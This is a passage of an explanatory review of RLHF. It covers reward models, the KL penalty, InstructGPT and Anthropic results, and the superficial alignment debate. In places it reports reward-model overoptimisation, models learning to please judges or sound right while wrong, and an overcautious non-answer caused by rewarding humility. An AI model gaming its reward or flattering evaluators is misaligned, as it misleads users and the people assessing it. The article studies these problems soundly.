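# Does RLHF improve quality, reduce errors and generalise? The claims and the evidence

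## What RLHF is and the three benefits claimed for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People pick the best of two or more outputs. A second model learns to predict their choices and gives each output a score, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. Early experiments applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and named RLHF as its training method. Most leading chat models since then have been trained with some version of it.

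RLHF suits tasks where a good result is easy to judge but hard to specify. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a humorous reply. Nobody has a formula for humour that a computer could optimise, but most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier.

Supporters claim that RLHF improves a model's work on tasks that no automatic score captures, reduces its errors, and produces behaviour that carries over to problems absent from the training. All three claims are harder to test than they look, and knowing how the training works helps explain why.

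### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It continues the text it is given, and answers questions only by accident. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with "George W. Bush" and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline for internet gambling rules and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which went through several kinds of further training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops. The base model already contained the fact, and the example cannot show which kind of further training made the difference.

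The first of these is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model trains to imitate them. This teaches the question-and-answer format and a good deal of style. But good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single right answer to imitate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes a deeper problem, which is that imitation does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. A made-up fact and an unexpected synonym both count only as departures from the example. The model also learns to imitate the bad examples along with the good.

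RLHF uses comparisons because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. They reproduce a real comparison in which someone had asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful in tone. The data record only the choice, not the reason for it. Lambert notes that every answer on offer may be wrong, in which case the label marks only the least bad one.

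### The reward model

The comparisons go into a reward model. Engineers usually build it from a copy of the SFT model, swapping the last layer for one that puts out a single number, the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. To connect rewards with choices they use a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the first answer has a reward of 1.2 and the second 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A reward of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and it is not the probability that the answer is true.

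Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with a the chosen answer and b the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second, so the less likely choice changes the reward model more. One prompt can supply many pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT and sets out the standard version of this pipeline. Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields six to 36 pairs.

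### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The language model is then trained. It generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person reads these answers. The reward model stands in for the labellers, although it was trained on only a limited sample of their judgements.

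That is a reason for caution. Chaudhari and colleagues stress that a reward model fitted to limited feedback can give inaccurate scores to text unlike anything in its training data, and a language model that trains hard enough against it will find such text. The name for this is overoptimisation: the score keeps rising while real quality falls. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a charge that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The full objective is to maximise

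average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from (normally the SFT model), and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀, taken over answers sampled from π. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the model from collapsing into a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

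With β at 0.05, a model whose answers get an average reward of 2.0 at a KL of 10 has a penalty of 0.5, which leaves 1.5. A second model with a reward of 2.3 at a KL of 20 has a penalty of 1.0, which leaves 1.3, so the first model scores higher on the objective despite its lower reward. This β is realistic, since *REBEL* (2024), a paper on a rival training algorithm, uses a KL coefficient of 0.05 for PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. A KL of 10 means that the model's answers are typically about 22,000 times as probable as they were before RLHF, but for an answer of 100 tokens that is an average increase of only about 10% per token.

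The objective also has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^( r(x, y) / β )

The formula reweights the starting model's own answers by reward. The reweighting can be drastic. At a β of 0.05, an advantage of 1.0 in reward multiplies an answer's odds by nearly half a billion. Actual training only approximates the formula. Still, the formula's only source of answers is the starting model, which bears on the dispute over whether RLHF teaches a model anything or only selects among answers it could already give.

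A reward model can be used to select answers without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, one draws N answers from a language model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and shifts its output only modestly, by a KL divergence that Stiennon and colleagues give as log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for the best of sixteen. Best-of-N is a useful check on RLHF because, if it does as well as the trained model, the training has reduced the computation needed to get good answers and perhaps done little else. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, keeps the training but drops the separate reward model and learns directly from the preference pairs.

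As of 2026, developers rarely use RLHF alone. Lambert describes it as one component of a longer process that also includes SFT and training on verifiable rewards, which are automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. The performance of a finished chat model is therefore poor evidence of what RLHF contributed. Experiments that change only the feedback provide better evidence.

### The three claims in testable form

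The quality claim, in testable form, is that a specified judge prefers the RLHF model's outputs to those of a specified alternative on tasks where automatic rewards miss much of what matters. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's output to the other's. A win rate of 50% means the judge has no overall preference. Summarisation is the classic case because its standard automatic reward, ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference summary, and a bad summary can share many words with a good one. A strict test would compare a model trained on human preferences with a model trained on ROUGE. If people liked the two models' summaries equally well, human feedback would have added no quality beyond what training on ROUGE achieves.

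Error reduction needs a different measure, since a judge can prefer a wrong answer. The claim is that an RLHF model produces fewer false or faulty outputs when checked against an answer key, a set of tests for a program, or the source document for a summary. Checking a summary against its source catches one kind of hallucination, a statement the input does not support, while an answer key catches another, a statement that is false about the world. A model may improve on one and not the other. A model that declines every question makes no false statements, so an error count means little without a count of useful answers.

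The generalisation claim is that RLHF also improves behaviour on problems absent from the feedback data. Researchers call test problems in-distribution if they resemble the training problems and out-of-distribution if they don't. The generalisation gap is the difference in performance between the two. A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better model. A model that scores 80 on familiar problems and 70 on unfamiliar ones has a gap of 10, while one that scores 60 and 58 has a gap of 2 but is worse on both. Test problems also vary in how much they differ from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from customers who had supplied no training data, which is a fairly small change. Stiennon and colleagues made a larger change by training on Reddit posts and testing on news articles. A model can also learn preferences that other people don't share, so evaluating it with a new group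 of judges tests generalisation too.

### Compared with what, and judged by whom

An early experiment shows how much the measured benefit of RLHF depends on the baseline. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 5,000 human comparisons to train OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Labellers preferred the result to the same language model without RLHF 88% of the time. They preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained on a different reward, the score of a classifier built from Amazon reviews. On summaries, labellers preferred the RLHF models to SFT models and even to summaries that people had written, but they preferred the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged, to the RLHF models' summaries.

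A win over a base model is the easiest to get and the hardest to interpret, because it includes whatever the model gained by learning to answer at all. Comparing against a base model prompted with a few worked examples removes some of that advantage. Comparing against an SFT model removes more, leaving what the preferences add beyond imitation. Showing that the reward had to come from people requires a comparison with a model trained in the same way on some other reward.

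The same goes for the other two claims. If a model makes up fewer facts than its base model, the improvement may have come from SFT, before labellers compared any outputs. Apparent generalisation may be an ability that the base model already had and that is now easier to elicit. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model could answer questions about computer code, which was rare in its fine-tuning data, but noted that GPT-3, the base model, could also do so with more careful prompting.

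Most early studies also relied on trained labellers to judge the outputs, often from the same pool that had supplied the training comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", since a good result shows that the model has fitted its labellers but leaves open whether the labellers were judging anything worthwhile. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four continuations for tone, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their labellers 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues instructed and monitored their labellers much more closely and agreed with them 77% of the time, though on choices between two summaries, where guessing would give 50%.

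Users know what they wanted, while a labeller has to guess it from the prompt. But users may not know whether they got it, particularly if they asked because they did not know the answer. Experts are better placed to spot subtle mistakes, but they are expensive, so samples stay small. Many chat benchmarks now use a language model as the judge, which is cheap and quick but measures agreement with that model's preferences. Scoring against an answer key avoids rewarding a response for its charm, but it is possible only where someone has already settled the answer. The claim about quality concerns tasks that have no answer key, so the evidence for it has to rest on somebody's preference. The evidence for the claim about errors can and should rest on more than that.

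Researchers interpret the evidence in three main ways. Some think feedback makes models better at the task, because people can recognise good work that they could neither specify nor easily produce. Others think it mostly brings out and restyles abilities that the base model already had. A third group thinks it trains models to win approval, so they get better at pleasing their judges whether or not they get better at the task.

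## The case that human feedback makes models better

The hopeful view of RLHF rests on the idea that judging work is usually easier than doing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, makes this one of its two main assumptions. The other is that a model can learn what users want accurately enough. Where judging is easier, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues had in mind something like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that changed the course of the game. A program that only copied expert players would have been unlikely to play it. Most useful work, unlike Go, has no clear winner, so human judgment has to take the place of the final score.

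Someone who demonstrates a task must know which steps lead to a good result. A judge only has to assess the result, and the reinforcement learning algorithm works out which steps to repeat. Leike and colleagues concede that judging is not always easier, since checking a bare yes or no can be as hard as finding the answer. They argue that it becomes easier if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. This is true of proofs but less obviously true of medical opinions, since a lay reader may find a wrong explanation convincing.

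RLHF also directs people's attention to the mistakes the model actually makes. Suppose a model tends to ignore word limits. Good human writers keep to the limit, so the fault never appears in their demonstrations, but it does appear when labellers compare the model's own answers. Training then changes which mistakes the model makes, which is a reason to keep collecting feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and chat models roughly once a week and gave the newest versions to crowdworkers. The crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly higher, and the team supported this result with controlled experiments that held the amount of data fixed.

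A comparison also includes an answer marked as worse. In SFT, the loss on an example answer y is −log π(y | x), which falls as y becomes more probable and has no term for bad answers. Bad answers lose probability only because the total must stay at 1, and good answers missing from the examples lose probability for the same reason. RLHF lowers the probability of low-scoring answers directly. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists this contrast between a model's own good and bad answers among RLHF's main advantages. Some supporters add that reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, can teach a model to admit ignorance.

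*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared training objectives across a range of model sizes. Learning from ranked preferences worked much better than imitation, and its lead often grew with model size. But learning only to separate good examples from bad worked about as well as imitation. Bad examples may therefore add little by themselves, and the benefit may come from information about degrees of quality.

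### The InstructGPT experiment

The best-known test of this reasoning is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT in OpenAI's web interface, and the labellers wrote some. The labellers also wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts.

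Earlier RLHF experiments on language mostly covered a single task, such as summarisation. Here, 46% of the prompts asked the model to generate text, 12% asked open questions and 11% asked for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English. The test prompts came from new customers.

The team trained models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters using the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, and compared them with GPT-3 and with SFT models. They also tested GPT-3 with a prefix containing worked examples, to prompt it to follow instructions. Two team members each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

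Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time (±4 points). They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. These results make a strong economic argument for RLHF, because training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at a million billion operations a second.)

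InstructGPT won 73% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. This is slightly higher than its win rate against GPT-3 with the prefix, even though labellers rated the SFT model above that version of GPT-3. The margins of error overlap, so the safest reading of both figures is about seven in ten.

The comparison with SFT does not perfectly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The SFT baseline made 16 passes over the demonstrations, while InstructGPT started from a different supervised model that had made two passes, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. InstructGPT also used labellers' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. If the labellers had spent that time writing more demonstrations, the SFT model would presumably have improved too, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

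The choice of training data also matters. Ouyang and colleagues trained one GPT-3 model on about a million examples from FLAN and another on a similar number from T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. But they also rated the SFT model, trained on only about 13,000 prompts, above both. Public datasets consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. So part of InstructGPT's advantage came from training on tasks closer to what customers wanted, rather than from RLHF.

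### Gains over GPT-3 and gains over imitation

On most other measures, the published comparison is with GPT-3, but adding the SFT model changes several of the results. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that announced the models, and combine all model sizes. The remaining rows come from Ouyang and colleagues and cover the largest models.

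| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with invented information, closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Outputs suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Toxicity score when asked to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| TruthfulQA answers scored true and informative by an automatic evaluator | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
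| Winogender score (1 means no gender preference) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |

Hallucination is the most striking case. On closed-domain tasks, where answers should draw only on the input, Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, 21% of the time against 41%. (The paper and the announcement give different rates for InstructGPT.) The SFT model, which was trained only to imitate demonstrations, made things up 7.8% of the time. On either figure for InstructGPT, the whole improvement over GPT-3 came from imitation, and InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often after RLHF as the SFT model did.

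A defender of RLHF could answer that the SFT model might have written shorter or emptier answers, which give it fewer chances to make things up. Ouyang and colleagues suspected something like this in their toxicity tests, where the SFT model was the least toxic but labellers liked its outputs least. This may be right, but it would support the claim that InstructGPT is more useful, and the hallucination figures would still not be evidence that RLHF reduces errors.

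TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, seems to point the other way. Nearly all of the improvement measured by the automatic evaluator came from RLHF. But Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created the benchmark, found in 2022 that the evaluator overrated InstructGPT. The model often hedged, and hedged answers tended to be truthful in the evaluator's training examples. Its long answers also tended to mention relevant facts without asserting them, which probably made them look more informative than they were. Human raters scored the model lower than the evaluator did. In the later conference version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues dropped the statement that InstructGPT was truthful and informative "about twice as often" as GPT-3. Both versions call the improvement in human ratings small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than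 GPT-3 of the same size.

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful text, and most of that reduction came from the SFT stage. When asked to be as offensive as possible, InstructGPT had a toxicity score of 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3 and 0.256 for the SFT model. It had become better at following instructions, which is what the labellers had rewarded.

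InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 on Winogender, which measures whether a model finds a sentence more likely with "he" or with "she". The SFT model showed a stronger preference than either, and InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. But the measure is crude, because a model that has become more confident overall will look more biased whether or not its choices follow a stereotype.

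### New judges, code and other languages

The team also checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of its 40 or so labellers. A separate group, hired through the same companies but without the screening test, preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did. The team also divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward models had little room to do better.

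This is good evidence against overfitting to particular individuals, but it covers only a narrow range of people. The training labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and all the labellers were paid to work on other people's prompts.

The claims about code and foreign languages have much less evidence behind them, because Ouyang and colleagues did not measure these abilities. They tried some prompts and printed a few that illustrated the point, though they did not select among the outputs for each prompt. Asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more writing exercises. Asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English. It also answered a question about a piece of code, but the team described the answer as not quite correct, and GPT-3 could answer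 the same question about half the time. The printed examples compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3, so if the ability to follow instructions did spread to unfamiliar tasks, training on demonstrations alone may have been enough.

The InstructGPT team also published failures. The model gave several possible reasons when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It also said there was no way to predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspected that they had caused the second failure by instructing labellers to reward humility. The labellers' judgement carried over to new questions, including some where it was inappropriate.

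### Losses on public benchmarks and a repair

RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some things. Researchers call such losses an alignment tax, because they result from making the model behave as people want. The table shows results for the largest models on four benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt. In SQuAD v2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage. In HellaSwag, it picks the most sensible continuation of a text. The last row is a translation test.

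| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The obvious remedy was a stronger KL penalty. On the smallest model, the team raised the coefficient β to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the losses on SQuAD and DROP never fully disappeared. What worked better was to carry on with some of GPT-3's original training during RLHF. The objective gains a term:

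average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ × average log π(pretraining text)

With γ at 27.8, training rewards the model for predicting ordinary text as well as for scoring highly on the reward model. This probably works better because the KL penalty restrains the model only on customers' prompts, while pretraining text covers nearly everything. Labellers liked the outputs about as much as before. OpenAI called the version trained with this mix InstructGPT.

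The repair was only partial, since InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed behind on the other three benchmarks. The table also shows that most of the loss on DROP had occurred by the SFT stage, before RLHF. Some of that loss was probably due to format, because F1 measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct but chatty answer scores badly. With worked examples to show the expected form, the SFT model scored 35.9 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3. The model trained with RLHF but without the mix still scored only 27.8, so format does not explain all of the loss.

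### Larger models and better writing

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that whether RLHF lowered benchmark accuracy depended on the size of the model. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they picked the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The team then measured average accuracy on seven benchmarks. Small models scored lower after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same as before when it contained some.

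RLHF improved the larger models on every benchmark except TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. But Anthropic compared them with base models and used no SFT stage apart from a method that builds the effect of a prompt into the model. The advantage disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, so RLHF had probably taught the larger models to recognise what kind of answer a question required more than it had taught them answers.

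The programming result is harder to dismiss because RLHF on one task improved performance on another, as measured by an automatic check. Bai and colleagues took models already trained on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversation. The models' scores rose on HumanEval, a benchmark that runs each program against tests. The team attributed this to the models becoming better at following instructions in general.

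They also tested how far the training could go. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a chat model against one of the two. The chat model's scores from both reward models rose until about 150,000 training samples. After that, its score from the reward model used in training rose above its score from the other, an early sign of overoptimisation. For much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

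The boldest claim for RLHF is that it can produce better work than the people who supplied the feedback. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose an assistant's side of conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the RLHF model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The team cautioned that the test was not adversarial and may not represent real tasks. Editors might also have chosen differently from the crowdworkers.

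*Llama 2* (2023), from Meta, suggests how RLHF might make a model write better than its annotators. It argues that a model trained by supervised fine-tuning can write only as well as the best annotator. When annotators compare responses instead, they can recognise a better one even if none of them would have written it. The paper proposes that the superior writing of language models is "fundamentally driven by RLHF".

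They proposed this but did not demonstrate it. The study they cite, by Gilardi and colleagues, found that ChatGPT labelled texts better than paid annotators. Labelling texts is a different skill from writing them, and ChatGPT's training had included much besides RLHF. The mechanism is still plausible, but it is limited because the better text must appear among the model's own samples before anyone can reward it.

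### What has changed since 2022

The models in these experiments are old and far weaker than current ones. Even at the time, a model's name didn't reliably show how it had been trained. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post on OpenAI's description of its models, text-davinci-002 was trained with a form of SFT. It learned to imitate demonstrations and its own outputs that labellers had rated seven out of seven, so it was a mistake to treat it as an example of RLHF. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF.

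RLHF is still in use, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it the dominant technique for aligning pretrained models with human goals and values. But language models now do much of the judging that people used to do, which Lambert attributes to the cost of human preference data. Typically, the judging model receives a prompt, two answers and a page of instructions much like those for a human labeller. Under one widely used set of instructions, it must weigh qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, and ignore the answers' length, their order and the names of the assistants that wrote them.

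Using a model as the judge weakens the link between current practice and the original argument. Leike and colleagues argued that people can recognise good work they could not produce, and Ouyang and colleagues tested the idea with people. When a model does the judging, the argument holds only if the model can recognise good work and its judgements match what people wanted.

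## The case that feedback mostly brings out what the model already has

A base model trains on far more good writing than any team of labellers could produce. Some researchers conclude that pretraining supplies nearly all of a chat model's ability, and that later training mostly selects a way of answering. The exact solution to the RLHF objective fits this view because it only reweights the starting model's answers. If the view is right, a small amount of feedback should improve the model a lot, and the reinforcement learning may be unnecessary.

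In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use when talking with users. Alignment here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including SFT, so the hypothesis covers more than RLHF. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from experiments that involved no human preferences.

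### The evidence from 2023

The results that made the view popular are old and concern models much weaker than current ones. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. They wrote 200 of the examples and took most of the rest from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than that of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

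These percentages include ties, so the crowd workers still preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases. A bigger problem is that the models had different base models. LIMA may have beaten text-davinci-003 because LLaMA was a better base, because 1,000 careful examples work better than RLHF, or both. A cleaner test would have applied RLHF to the same LLaMA. The team ran one such test with SFT data instead of RLHF, and LIMA beat a LLaMA of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. So the quality of examples can matter more than their number, at least when crowd workers are the judges.

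Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned models with their base models one token at a time. They had a tuned model, such as Llama 2 Chat, write an answer by always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements were over words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In one answer about a dog breed, the base model also ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first.

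These figures somewhat overstate the support for the hypothesis, because at every position the base model continues a text that the tuned model has already shaped. On its own, the base model would make a different choice about once every four or five tokens and would soon be writing a different answer. The share of changed tokens also does not measure how much they matter. The word "cannot" may decide whether the user gets any help, and one wrong digit ruins a calculation.

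The same team then tried to get a tuned model's behaviour from a base model by prompting alone. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three worked examples, about 1,000 tokens, in front of every question. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary questions and ChatGPT scored the safety of the answers to 200 harmful ones. The 70-billion-parameter base Llama 2 averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, while Meta's RLHF version averaged 4.67. At 7 billion parameters, the RLHF version scored higher, with 4.47 against 4.33 for the base model with URIAL.

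This is impressive for three examples. But Lin and colleagues had modelled the examples on the way ChatGPT answers, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary, and human feedback had helped to produce that style. URIAL shows that a strong base model can copy the style once someone has found it, but not that the feedback was unnecessary. Lin and colleagues also thought that tuning might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

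OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) offers a more direct comparison because it gives exam scores for the same model before and after RLHF. On multiple-choice questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Some individual scores changed more. The score on the LSAT, a law school admission test, rose from 67.0% to 72.0%, while the score on SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. That seems fair for exams where the model only has to pick a letter. The comparison has little bearing on essays or advice, where RLHF had the most to offer.

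The result also describes training on human preferences as OpenAI practised it at the time. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards has since raised scores on hard exams substantially. In its 2025 paper on the R1 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a base model with automatic checks of its final answers and no SFT. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. RLHF did not produce this gain, since the reward came from an answer key, but the gain does show that exam ability is not fixed once pretraining ends.

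### Where prompts and small datasets fell short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten. The table compares some of their results with those of the developer's own tuned version of each model.

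| Model | First turn, base with URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, base with URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting roughly matched tuning with Llama 2 70B, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, but fell behind with the newer models. Prompted models did much worse on the second turn, partly because the prompt contained only single-turn examples. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

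They also found that sampling settings made a large difference to the base models, which supports the hypothesis. With the settings used for URIAL, which always take the most probable token and penalise repetition, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Mistral scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Some of a base model's apparent inability to follow instructions therefore comes from poorly chosen sampling settings. The tuned version gave good answers under almost any settings.

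The hypothesis also implies that a small set of examples should get a model close to its best performance. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with objective scores. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset allowed. Performance grew roughly as a power law in the number of examples, so more data kept helping, though by less each time. When they had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type, they found that formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall as the data grew.

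Their most telling experiment compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems right, and the mathematics version got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o apparently favoured a chatty presentation even when the answer was wrong. This is a serious problem for LIMA's original evidence, which consisted almost entirely of preferences.

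Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, had already found something similar with human judges. They fine-tuned base models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on this broad mix of answers did not improve scores on tests of factual knowledge and coding, and lowered some. The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT, and crowd workers without expertise or much time missed the errors. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

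This experiment supports the idea that ability comes from the base model and tuning supplies the style. But it also means that crowd workers' approval of LIMA cannot show that LIMA was as able as the models it was compared with. Fine-tuning is also not limited to style, since training on ChatGPT's answers to one narrow kind of factual question raised accuracy on that kind of question.

Base models are still hard to test fairly. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a set of 236 questions on literary and linguistic analysis, includes two base models, from the Ministral 3 and DeepSeek V3 families. On the 222 questions used for the comparison, human graders gave them 2.5% and 2.7% of the available marks, far less than their post-trained versions received. But the base models also had different prompts and output limits, which very likely lowered their scores. The comparison also covers all the post-training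 together, so the contribution of human feedback is unknown.

### Measuring how superficial tuning is

Part of the quarrel comes from vague words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed to replace them with a length:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given access to model θ

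The program can contain a prompt, training data or changes to the model's parameters. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but a very long one otherwise. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the team searched for short programs that worked, whose lengths give an upper limit.

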